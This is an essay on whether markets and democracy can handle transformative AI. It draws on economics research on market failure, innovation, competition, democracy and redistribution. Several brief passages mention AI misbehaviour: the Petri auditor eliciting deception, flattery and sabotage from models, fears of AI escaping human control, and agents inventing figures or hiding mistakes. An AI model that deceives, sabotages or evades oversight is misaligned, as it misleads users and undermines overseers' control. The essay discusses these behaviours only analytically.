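# Can Capitalism and Democracy Be Relied On to Deliver a Safe and Prosperous Future Under Rapid Technological Change?

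## The question and the ideas it rests on

Over two centuries, countries with private enterprise and elected government used steam power, electricity and the computer to raise living standards far above those of 1800. People now disagree about whether the same institutions will do as well with transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some expect they will, with the adjustments such societies usually make. Others expect competition to push companies into releasing dangerous systems too early, or AI to weaken the conditions under which markets and elections served most people.

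In this dispute, capitalism means an economy in which private owners hold most firms, and firms compete for profit and can freely enter markets. Democracy means government that voters choose in competitive elections and that the law binds, with free speech and free association. Either can exist without much of the other. Chile under Pinochet had private firms but no elections, while Britain still held elections after nationalising its coal and railways in the years following 1945. Goldstein and Salib (2026), whose *Liberalism Forever* defends both institutions for the age of AI and well beyond it, note that every advanced liberal country runs on a mixture. The dispute is about that mixture, in which private firms work under rules that elected governments write.

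### What "relied on" could mean

Two people who say that capitalism and democracy can be relied on may agree about very little. There are at least four distinct positions.

- (a) Ordinary competition and elections suffice. Customers leave companies whose products fail them, voters throw out governments that do badly, and AI needs no special treatment.
- (b) They suffice with the kind of regulation democracies already use, such as product testing, liability law, antitrust, and taxes that pay for benefits.
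- (c) They are necessary but need new institutions first. Abolishing markets or elections would be a mistake, yet neither will cope until society builds something it now lacks, for instance an international body with the power to inspect data centres.
- (d) They make matters worse. The contest for profit or for votes is itself a source of the danger, and some other arrangement would do better.

The border between (b) and (c) is blurry, and many of the serious proposals fall near it. Goldstein and Salib recommend adapting the existing toolkit, which sounds like (b). But they allow that the updating may have to be radical, and some of their own suggestions have no precedent in any democracy: legal rights and duties for AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and limits on AI voting so that no one can win an election by buying the most computing power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company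 Anthropic, also takes a position near the border. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a form of (b) in which the United States would treat powerful models roughly as it treats airliners, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block release. But he adds that the most powerful systems may before long look more like weaponizable nuclear material than like aircraft, and at that point he would want more aggressive measures.

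Goldstein and Salib also compare markets and democracy with the alternatives. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that seizes power and has a 20% chance of steering society to half of the best feasible outcome, or 10% of it on average. If markets and democracy were certain to reach 45%, they would be the better bet. Goldstein and Salib would still back them at 10% if every alternative did worse. This is a sensible way to choose among institutions, but the best one available may still not be safe to rely on.

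### How sensible choices add up to bad results

Most of the difference between (a) and (b) comes from what economists call market failure. A standard theorem of economics shows that, under certain assumptions, competitive markets reach a result in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. These assumptions never hold perfectly. Five ideas cover most of the ways markets fail and how people respond.

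An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Each driver, for example, adds to the risk that somebody else gets hurt in a crash. Governments can make the person who causes a harm pay for it, through a tax equal to the harm or by letting victims sue. Very large harms from AI are harder to handle this way. A company whose model helps a stranger make a pathogen can pay damages only up to what the company is worth, and after a sufficiently bad disaster there would be no court to collect them. Goldstein and Salib reply that almost all external harms are local, and that the effects most likely to reach everybody are good ones, such as scientific discoveries. That seems right as a generalisation about the past, but people who worry about AI catastrophe are worried about an exception to it.

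A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that a seller cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. A flood barrier, for example, protects every house behind it, including those whose owners paid nothing. Published research on making AI models safe is also a public good. Rivals can copy it for free, so a firm that considers only its own profit will spend too little on it.

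The economist George Akerlof described the problem of hidden information about quality in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on a lot are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the owners of good cars will keep them, and only the bad cars will sell. Someone who buys access to an AI model is worse off than the car buyer, because even specialists may not be able to inspect the model. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic then blacked out the most important evidence in their report, and a co-founder explained that it could have helped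 competitors.

A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached. The classic case is ice hockey before players wore helmets. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* starts with a Boston Bruins player who had been hit in the brain by a stick. It then cites the reasons *Newsweek* gave in 1969 for why other players still would not wear helmets, which included vanity and the belief that a helmet put its wearer at a disadvantage. The teaching site EconPort reproduces more of the passage, including a player who admitted that going without a helmet was silly and explained, "I don't because the other guys don't."

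To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose a bare-headed player gains 3 from an edge over a rival in a helmet, the rival loses 3, and the risk of injury from going bare-headed subtracts 2. If the rival wears a helmet, you get 3 − 2 = 1 by taking yours off and 0 by keeping it on. If the rival is bare-headed, the edges cancel and you get −2 by taking yours off, but −3 by keeping it on. So each player takes the helmet off whatever the other does, and both end up at −2, when both would have had 0 with helmets on.

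The way out is a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once so that none loses ground by obeying it. In hockey, it was a league rule that made helmets compulsory. An economics column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favoured such a rule when they voted by secret ballot, even though they would not wear helmets without one. For the same reason, a company that lobbies for regulation while racing its rivals may be sincere.

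The hockey players mainly endangered themselves, which shows that competition can reduce safety even when no bystander gets hurt. For frontier companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models of the day, cutting corners on safety may both bring a competitive advantage and leave outsiders to bear most of the harm. The strength of the incentive to cut corners depends on how the race works. A common rule helps only if it covers every serious competitor, including those in other countries, and somebody can check who is obeying.

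### Two tests

A future is safe, as the term is used here, if society avoids catastrophe, meaning harm too large for it to undo, up to human extinction. It is prosperous if the gains from AI reach most people.

An institution can pass the prosperity test and fail the safety test, or the reverse. The United States in October 1962 had widely shared growth but came within a few decisions of nuclear war. Amodei describes the opposite case, an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", where there is no catastrophe but most people's labour loses its value. Butterick's scenario in *Extinction-level capitalism* is harder to classify. AI works as its makers intend and living standards broadly improve in the near term, but the concentration of capital gradually corrodes liberal democracy. Butterick thinks the shift could be irreversible, and a permanent loss of self-government arguably counts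 as a safety failure too.

The tests also differ in how much failure is acceptable. If the gains go to the wrong people for five years, the next government can tax and redistribute them. Succeeding in 29 years out of 30 is a good record for prosperity but a terrible one for avoiding extinction. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 26% over 30 years. A person can therefore consistently hold (a) or (b) about prosperity and (c) about safety.

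### Why speed matters

Markets and elections work largely by correcting mistakes after people make them. Customers notice a bad product and stop buying it. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters only have to see that things are going badly to remove whoever is in charge, without knowing the best policy in advance. All of this takes time, and the calendar more or less fixes how much. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four.

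The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

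If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in one term of the House. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in that time and about ten thousandfold over a presidential term. The last figure only extrapolates the present rate and is not a forecast. But what a legislator learns about AI's abilities during one campaign will be badly out of date by the next, and a bill can take longer than that to pass.

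The doubling time of METR's time horizon looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear what a horizon means. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks are cleaner than real work and the people who set the times lack an employee's background. Models also lag in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test from the November update in which models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

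The sharpest objection comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures that two frontier companies had published about their own researchers' work to estimate the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. A gap of that size would not matter for long if task length in real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, because it would reach today's benchmark level in under two years. Naam's more important claim is that it is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening.

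He may be right about that, but the pace would still be fast by government standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, with humans still central to the work, its agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March to 46% in October, a period less than a third as long as a two-year House term.

Economic growth could also outpace elections. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* considers the case for growth of 20 to 30% a year, which assumes that AI eventually automates any task a human can do. Even 20% growth would double the economy within one presidential term. But rapid change may also strengthen the case for existing institutions. Goldstein and Salib argue that the power to reverse a policy is more valuable when the future is harder to predict, and AI could make it cheaper to detect fraud and check compliance.

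### Who holds what

The camps overlap, and few of them line up neatly with one of the four readings.

- Defenders of liberal institutions, Goldstein and Salib among them, expect markets under democratic rules to manage the change if governments adapt the tools they have.
- Accelerationists think the larger risk is slowing AI down and losing or delaying its benefits.
- The AI safety community, a small world of nonprofits and researchers, chiefly fears that advanced AI will escape human control, and Mother Jones reports that its most extreme fears have moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years, while many of its premises remain hotly contested.
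- Researchers in AI ethics concentrate on harms from systems already in use, such as biased or unaccountable decisions.
- Critics of the comparison with past inventions, including Butterick and the forum essay *The benevolence of the butcher*, doubt that the conditions which made earlier technology good for most people will hold for AI.
- Some heads of frontier companies, like Amodei, build the systems and ask the government for rules that would bind them and their rivals alike.
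- Anticapitalists blame private ownership and the profit motive themselves, and want an economy that depends on them less or not at all.

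## Why markets are expected to spread the benefits of invention

People who trust markets with AI can point to two centuries of growth and a theory of what caused it. Prices let people act on knowledge that is spread across many others. The prospect of a temporary monopoly gives people a reason to invent, and competition then passes most of the gain on to buyers. Some supporters of markets now argue that competition will make AI safe as well as cheap, but that claim is newer and has much less evidence behind it.

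### Prices and scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could know enough to run an economy well. A planner who knew everybody's wants, resources and methods could work out the rest mathematically, but this knowledge is scattered in pieces among many people. A shipper, for instance, knows which freighter is about to sail half empty. Many such facts would be out of date by the time a planning office had gathered them, and often they could not be recorded in a statistical table at all.

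Hayek's main example was tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal. The price rises, which gives everyone who buys tin a reason to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those substitutes economise too. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin has become scarce.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Nobody knows which of its thousands of possible uses will matter, but a hospital or a freight company can judge from its knowledge of its own work whether a model is worth the price. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. If he was right, a planner would do worst when change is very fast.

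However, prices leave out externalities. If a smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, tin will be too cheap, and users responding reasonably to its price will use too much of it.

### Creative destruction

Hayek's argument is mostly about making good use of what people already know how to do. Joseph Schumpeter, another Austrian economist, was more interested in where innovations come from. He described capitalism as creative destruction, in which growth comes from new products and firms that displace old ones. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt modeled the idea mathematically in 1992, and *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) gives a compact version of the model.

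In the model, one firm at a time makes the best available version of something the rest of the economy needs. Workers choose between producing it and doing research. Each innovation multiplies its quality by a factor γ, which is greater than 1, and the innovator drives the previous leader out of business. If innovations arrive at an average rate of λz a year, where z is the amount of research labour and λ its productivity, the expected growth rate is

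g = λz × ln γ

The growth formula uses a logarithm because improvements compound. If innovations arrive once every five years on average and each raises quality by 10%, growth is 0.2 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9% a year. With one such innovation every year, growth would be about 9.5%.

How much research people do depends on what an innovation is worth to whoever makes it. This value is V = π / (r + λz), where π is the yearly monopoly profit, r is the interest rate, and λz is the rate at which new innovations arrive and displace the old one. At 5% interest, an innovation that earns $100 million a year would be worth $2 billion if nothing could ever displace it, but only $400 million if new innovations arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year. So expecting fast progress in the future makes innovating today less rewarding.

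Monopoly profit therefore motivates the innovator, but until the next innovation comes along, the firm charges more than its product costs to make, and some buyers who would have paid that cost go without. If rivals could copy every invention immediately, prices would fall and nobody could recover what they had spent on research. Patents are a compromise between these two problems.

In the model, a market without government intervention can do too little or too much research, so growth can be too slow or too fast. Innovators ignore the benefit to later inventors who build on their work, which leads to too little research. They also ignore the profits they destroy at the firm they replace, which leads to too much. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reports that most empirical studies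 find the first effect larger, so that economies do too little research. But such studies compare the value of shared knowledge with lost profits, and do not account for the danger of the invention itself.

Markets and the profit motive are also much older than sustained growth, so they cannot fully explain it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that before the industrial revolution, people often knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to improve. Growth could sustain itself once knowledge of what worked and knowledge of why it worked began to advance each other. The India Forum's *Innovation as Destiny* explains that Mokyr calls this combination "useful knowledge". In his account, societies also had to be open to new ideas and willing to let them disrupt existing arrangements.

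Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Aghion and Howitt shared the other half. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), warns that established companies and interest groups will block innovation if societies handle the conflicts it causes badly. Nobel Prize Outreach's teaching slides, *Economic sciences 2025* (2025), add that society needs to support the people who suffer from creative destruction. Markets do not manage these conflicts or support these people by themselves, so the prize-winning theory is closer to a case for markets inside a well-run state than for markets alone.

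### How much innovators keep

Innovators appear to keep only a small share of what their inventions are worth. In the best-known evidence for this, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. If they kept most of that value, growth could be fast and still leave most people behind.

An innovation that lowers the cost of a product can lead to either a lower price or a higher profit. If the cost and the price both fall by a dollar, buyers get the whole gain. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings they created, and he judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up, while the savings continued.

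A rough calculation shows why an innovator who starts with 7% of the savings from an invention ends up with a much smaller share of their total value. Suppose the invention saves $1 a year for ever, and discount future money at 9% a year. The savings are worth about $11.11 today. The innovator's profit, which starts at 7 cents and shrinks by a fifth each year, is worth about 24 cents, or 2.2% of the total. At a discount rate of 5%, the share would be 1.4%. The number depends on the assumptions, but it stays small under any reasonable ones. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators captured only a minuscule fraction.

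A sceptical comment on Econlib (2004), published soon after the first version, argued that corporate profits were only about 10 or 15% of GDP and that much of this was an ordinary return on buildings and equipment, so little was left to attribute to innovation. The commentator was not surprised by a low estimate but doubted that anyone should treat 2.2% as settled. This seems like the right attitude, because the general finding is believable but the exact figure isn't.

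The estimate should also be applied to AI with caution because it is an average over a whole economy and ends in 2001, before the largest technology companies grew to anything near their present size. If competition had weakened badly since then, innovators might now keep much more. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, argue that evidence on concentration, markups and mergers does not show a widespread decline in competition. This is some reason to think Nordhaus's result still roughly holds for the economy as a whole, though a single industry with a few leading firms could easily be an exception.

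The estimate also does not show how the other 97.8% is divided among consumers and other producers. A person who loses a job to a new technology may get back only a little of it through cheaper goods. The estimate does not measure whether wages keep up, and it does not subtract harm to bystanders.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is probably the best-known optimist about AI and markets. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he cites Nordhaus's figure as proof that innovation in a market is philanthropic, because society gets about 50 times as much of the value as the innovator does. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from the same year, he argues that the owner of a valuable technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so AI companies will want everybody on the planet as a customer, much as carmakers and computer makers did. This is a good argument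 about who will get to use AI, but it doesn't show that everyone will have an income to buy it with. Selling to everybody also means selling to some people who intend harm.

### Whether more competition means more innovation

Schumpeter's theory implies that tougher competition should reduce invention, because profit is the reward for inventing. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that competition could just as well increase it. A monopolist that invents something partly replaces a profit it already earns, so it has less to gain than a firm with no such profit.

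Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, concluded that competition can both encourage and discourage innovation, and that which effect is stronger depends on how much competition there already is. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. It peaked near the median industry's level of competition, where margins were about 5%.

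Their explanation depends on how close the firms in an industry are to each other in technology. For example, suppose a technological leader earns a profit of 10, a firm that trails it earns 0, and two firms at the same level earn 5 each. Tougher competition then reduces the leader's profit to 9 and the level firms' profits to 1 each, while the trailing firm still earns 0.

| Firm that innovates | Gain under mild competition | Gain under tough competition |
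|---|---|---|
| One of two level firms, which becomes the leader | 10 − 5 = 5 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| A trailing firm, which catches up | 5 − 0 = 5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Tough competition makes evenly matched firms keener to get ahead and trailing firms less keen to catch up. When competition is mild, firms in most industries are evenly matched, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already intense, one firm quickly gets ahead and most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition slows innovation.

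Innovation may also affect competition, since a successful inventor can come to dominate its market. The study therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

Later studies have had mixed results. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 study, and Van Reenen list results that support the inverted U from Switzerland, the Netherlands, France and South Africa. They also list a positive relationship in Spain and a reanalysis of the British data that found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards. They judge that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well", and that the link is more often positive than negative. The few policy experiments are also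 inconclusive. Innovation rose after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but one study of price-fixing cartels found more innovation while the cartels lasted than after prosecutors ended them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, fitted a different kind of curve to the original data and put the probability that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases above 99%. This result depends on his assumption, also made in the original analysis, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He was also unsure whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition. The evidence that innovation falls at high levels of competition is therefore rather weak, though the broader claim that some competition is good for innovation is better supported.

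Frontier AI companies probably resemble the level firms in this theory, with several close together and each trying to pull ahead. If so, competition among them should produce more innovation. That is good for people who mainly want cheaper and better AI, but much less so for those who think AI is already moving faster than governments can follow. None of these studies measured whether the innovations were safe.

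### Whether competition supplies safety too

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026), who writes on technology policy at the American Enterprise Institute, describes a conversation with a man who feared that the pressure to release AI models would lead companies to skimp on testing. Rinehart replied that the pressure had instead led companies to improve alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. He said they needed better alignment tools to release new models quickly, so they built them.

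Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. It uses long, realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and similar behaviour from a model, and a second model scores the results. Before such tools existed, companies had no convenient alignment score that their engineers could try to improve. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell a lot at Anthropic, and Rinehart reports significant progress at Google and OpenAI too.

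The usual commercial explanation for such a trend is that unreliable models are hard to sell, though Rinehart doesn't spell this out. A company will not let an AI agent handle its payroll if the agent invents figures or hides its mistakes. When AI acts on a customer's behalf, much of what safety researchers call alignment is part of the product's quality.

Rinehart has shown that alignment scores improved during a period of intense competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. xAI competed in the same market, and he calls it "a different story altogether". Researchers who cared about safety, or companies that feared regulation, might have produced the same tools without that competition. When engineers work to raise a score, it can also improve faster than the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

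Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies become safe mainly by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it. If a society stops because the next step might be dangerous, it gives up the knowledge it would need to manage the danger. This is a strong argument about errors that a society can survive, but it barely applies to an error that nobody would be able to correct. Rinehart also grants that the trend is not guaranteed to hold for much more capable models.

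Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* is less guarded. It calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error. It recommends letting AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can, and having governments and businesses use AI to defend against those who misuse it.

### Who gains from a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build services on it, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then the two sides bargain over fees, and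 finally the agencies decide how much extra training to do and how much to sell.

The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, for several reasons.

1. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more.
2. Some of the new sales come from people who would otherwise not have bought at all, but many come from rival agencies.
3. The agency counts every customer it takes from a rival as a gain. For the industry, that gain and the rival's loss largely cancel out.

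Tsoy's formulas imply that when five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on his scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one agency's costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to that agency as to the industry. If accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, the agencies will aim for roughly 1.9 times as much data as the industry would choose. Competition produces more protection here, the reverse of the hockey players' trap, because protection wins customers.

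The provider, by contrast, has no accidents of its own to pay for, so it profits from safety only by charging higher fees. Suppose it could spend $100,000 on training that would save each of five agencies $30,000. The training would be worthwhile because the total benefit is $150,000. But if bargaining gives the provider only half of that benefit, it gets back $75,000 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gladly share the cost, but each bargains separately, and none will pay for a benefit that goes mostly to its rivals.

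As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. Accidents don't become more common, but effort is wasted because five agencies each do work that the provider could have done once. If the provider's training is so extensive that the agencies do none, any shortfall in it makes the service less safe.

More competitors do not always help, even here. Each additional agency takes sales from the others, so each has less to gain from a given improvement. When there are only a few agencies, adding another can reduce the total amount of safety work.

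Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, fees rise to compensate and safety stays the same. Who in the supply chain pays for an accident matters much less than whether anyone does.

Customers who are harmed by a product can usually do something about it. A traveller who gets bad advice knows about it, can complain or sue, and can book elsewhere next time. But a third party who is harmed was never a customer, so he has no business to take away. A fraudster whose AI-written emails work has no reason to complain, and the people he cheats may never learn which model wrote them.

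In the same formulas, if accidents are again inversely proportional to safety data, the amount of data firms aim for rises with the square root of the accident costs they could avoid. If they bear a quarter of those costs, they aim for half as much data as if they bore all of them. If they bear 1%, they aim for a tenth as much, and if they bear nothing, they do no safety training beyond what the model came with. Competition multiplies a firm's existing incentive to avoid accidents, so it has no effect when the firm has no such incentive.

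Some safety work protects both users and other people. An agent that has learned not to deceive its user may also be less likely to deceive others, and at least some of the progress that Rinehart describes probably carries over. But a customer who wants help with a crime would prefer a model that doesn't refuse, so competition for that customer encourages companies to make their models less safe for others, unless the law or other customers discourage it.

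Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and deals only with smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data increases. He also assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive its rivals out of the market. He argues that having several competing providers would not change the main results, but the providers he considers compete for contracts and do not race to release a model first.

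## Why democracies are expected to correct market failures

If people harmed by an AI model are not customers of the company that made it, they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere, but in a democracy they can vote. This is the main reason to expect elected governments to address harms that markets ignore. Supporters of democracy usually add that it makes countries richer and spreads gains that markets would leave with a few people.

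### Famine and the free press

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a substantial famine. People starve in a famine mainly because they cannot afford food, so a government can usually save them by giving them an income, for instance through paid public works. Sen thinks this is easy for any government that seriously tries. Newspapers and opposition parties make it hard for an elected government to ignore the hunger, because they publicise it and voters can punish a government that does nothing.

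Sen mainly compares China with India. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, and the government kept the policies that caused it in place for three full years. Nobody could openly challenge those policies because China had no opposition parties, free press or contested elections. India's economy was in many ways doing worse than China's. India had famines under British rule until 1943, but Sen says they stopped once it had several parties and a free press.

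*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) uses the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 as evidence against Sen's claim about democracy and famine. Whether Bihar refutes him depends on how many people died there and how many deaths make a famine "substantial". The Crooked Timber blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's government harassed journalists and censored much of the news. It argues that the country was still a democracy in the sense Sen's theory needs, because its newspapers would have reported a famine and Mugabe could not keep ruling against the people's wishes. Three years later, he came second in the first round of an election but stayed in power after violence drove his opponent out of the run-off. Cases like this are awkward for Sen, because if his defenders can decide after a famine that the country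 was never a real democracy, no famine could count against his claim.

Democracies also seem to do less about deaths that don't make news. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that ordinary deprivation killed so many more people in India than in China that the difference exceeded the death toll of the whole Chinese famine every eight years or so.

Sen himself calls famine in many ways the easiest case. The victims are visible, officials know what to do, and hunger usually builds over months. A wave of AI-enabled fraud would be similar, since its victims would complain and governments have some idea how to respond. But if an AI catastrophe came without smaller disasters beforehand, newspapers and voters would have nothing to react to until it was too late.

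### Secure property and elected government

Sen's argument is about preventing disasters. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more broadly that prosperity comes from "inclusive" institutions, which protect most people's property, let them enter any trade, and spread political power widely. "Extractive" institutions let a small group take what others produce. People then have little reason to invest, and the ruling group has a reason to block new technology, because creative destruction could ruin its businesses and enrich its challengers.

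The best-known evidence for this comes from the death rates of European colonists. As *The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) summarises the argument, Europeans settled where they could survive and created institutions that protected individual liberty. Where disease killed them, they set up institutions to extract local resources instead of settling. These differences have lasted, so countries where more settlers died are less democratic today.

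Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tested a narrower claim about electoral democracy. They note that democratisation in this sense would bring North Korea closer to the average of electoral democracies, which include Bangladesh and Nepal, rather than turn it into South Korea.

Their data cover 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 switches to democracy and 71 switches back. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because dictatorships tend to fall during recessions and a new democracy starts out poor. So they compared countries whose GDP per head had followed a similar path over the previous four years, and allowed for permanent differences between countries and for global ups and downs. In their preferred version, democracy adds about 0.79% to GDP per head in the first year, and about 96.3% of a gain carries over from each year to the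 next. The gain therefore builds up to

0.79% ÷ (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

In the same version, the gain after 25 years is about 17%. Two other methods gave somewhat higher figures. One modelled which countries were likely to democratise, given their recent GDP, and gave more weight to the most comparable ones. The other used regional waves of democratisation, which a single country's economic prospects probably do not cause. The study's headline figure is about 20% over 25 years, or roughly 0.7% a year.

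The gain also comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years. That is a long time given how fast AI is changing, but established democracies do not have to wait for the benefits to start.

Democratisation also led to more economic reform, higher taxes, more schooling and fewer child deaths, and probably to more investment. But Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Innovation should raise total factor productivity, so the study provides little evidence that democracies are better at inventing things.

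The main objection is that the countries that democratised may have pulled ahead even without elections, for example because they were best placed to use new foreign technology. The method would then credit democracy with the difference. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reanalysed the same data but let each country benefit from global technological progress to a different degree. The estimated long-run effect of democracy fell from about 21% to between 4% and 6%, and was no longer clearly different from zero. In a separate analysis, they found that countries that protect investors from expropriation have higher output. This fits the theory of inclusive institutions, but it is evidence for the benefits of secure property more than for those of elections.

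Other reanalyses fall in between or agree with the original. *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022) also allows for different trends and finds an average gain of about 10%, with large differences between countries. It shows that dropping between 3% and 7% of the observations makes the original result from regional waves statistically insignificant. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) reports six estimates of the long-run effect, from 16% to 26%.

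China is the obvious counterexample, as it grew faster than almost any democracy without ever holding competitive national elections. It has little influence on the result of a study that counts every country equally. Narita and Sudo weight countries by the size of their economies, which gives China much more influence, and they conclude that democracy slowed growth between 2001 and 2019. They report that the result still holds without the weights, and also when they exclude China and the United States. But their main estimate implies that the difference in political systems between those two countries accounted for about six percentage points of growth a year. That is hard to believe, particularly as the estimate relies on historical variables such as settler deaths, which probably affect growth in ways other than through democracy. Narita and Sudo concede that none of these variables is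 ideal.

Sen had already answered the claim that authoritarian governments are better for growth. He pointed to Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world. He also argued that the policies behind East Asia's success, such as openness to trade, schooling and land reform, did not require a dictatorship. The same party ruled China during both the famine and the boom, which suggests that results under autocracy depend heavily on who is in charge. Overall, democracy seems unlikely to reduce a country's growth much and fairly likely to bring a gain, though probably one smaller than 20%.

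### Voting for a share

Even if democracy did nothing for growth, voters could use it to share the gains from AI. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) gives the standard account of how. Most people earn less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. A majority can therefore gain from a tax that takes the same share of everyone's income and funds an equal grant to everyone. In their model, voters don't tax everything because people work less when taxes are high.

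Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, use a simpler version in which taxation just wastes some money. Suppose a tax rate of t wastes t²/2 of mean income. A voter who earns y in a country with mean income m ends up with

(1 − t)y + tm − (t²/2)m

The first term is what she keeps of her earnings, and the other two make up the grant. Raising the tax rate slightly costs her y per unit of increase and adds m − tm to the grant, where tm is the extra waste. She wants the rate to rise until the cost equals the gain, at t = 1 − y/m.

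If the median income is 60 and the mean is 100, the median voter prefers a rate of 40%, and that rate wins. The median voter and everybody richer will vote against a party that proposes 50%, and the median voter and everybody poorer will vote against one that proposes 30%.

If automation then raises the mean to 200 but all the gains go to people at the top, the median stays at 60 and the median voter's preferred rate rises to 70%.

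| | Kept earnings | Grant | Median voter's net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, tax 40% | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| Mean 200, tax still 40% | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Mean 200, tax 70% | 18 | 91 | 109 |

Her net income rises from 68 to 109, although she earns no more than before. Most of the increase would happen without any new vote, because the old tax rate applies to a much larger economy. A country that already redistributes a lot when automation arrives therefore needs much less from its politicians than one that starts with none.

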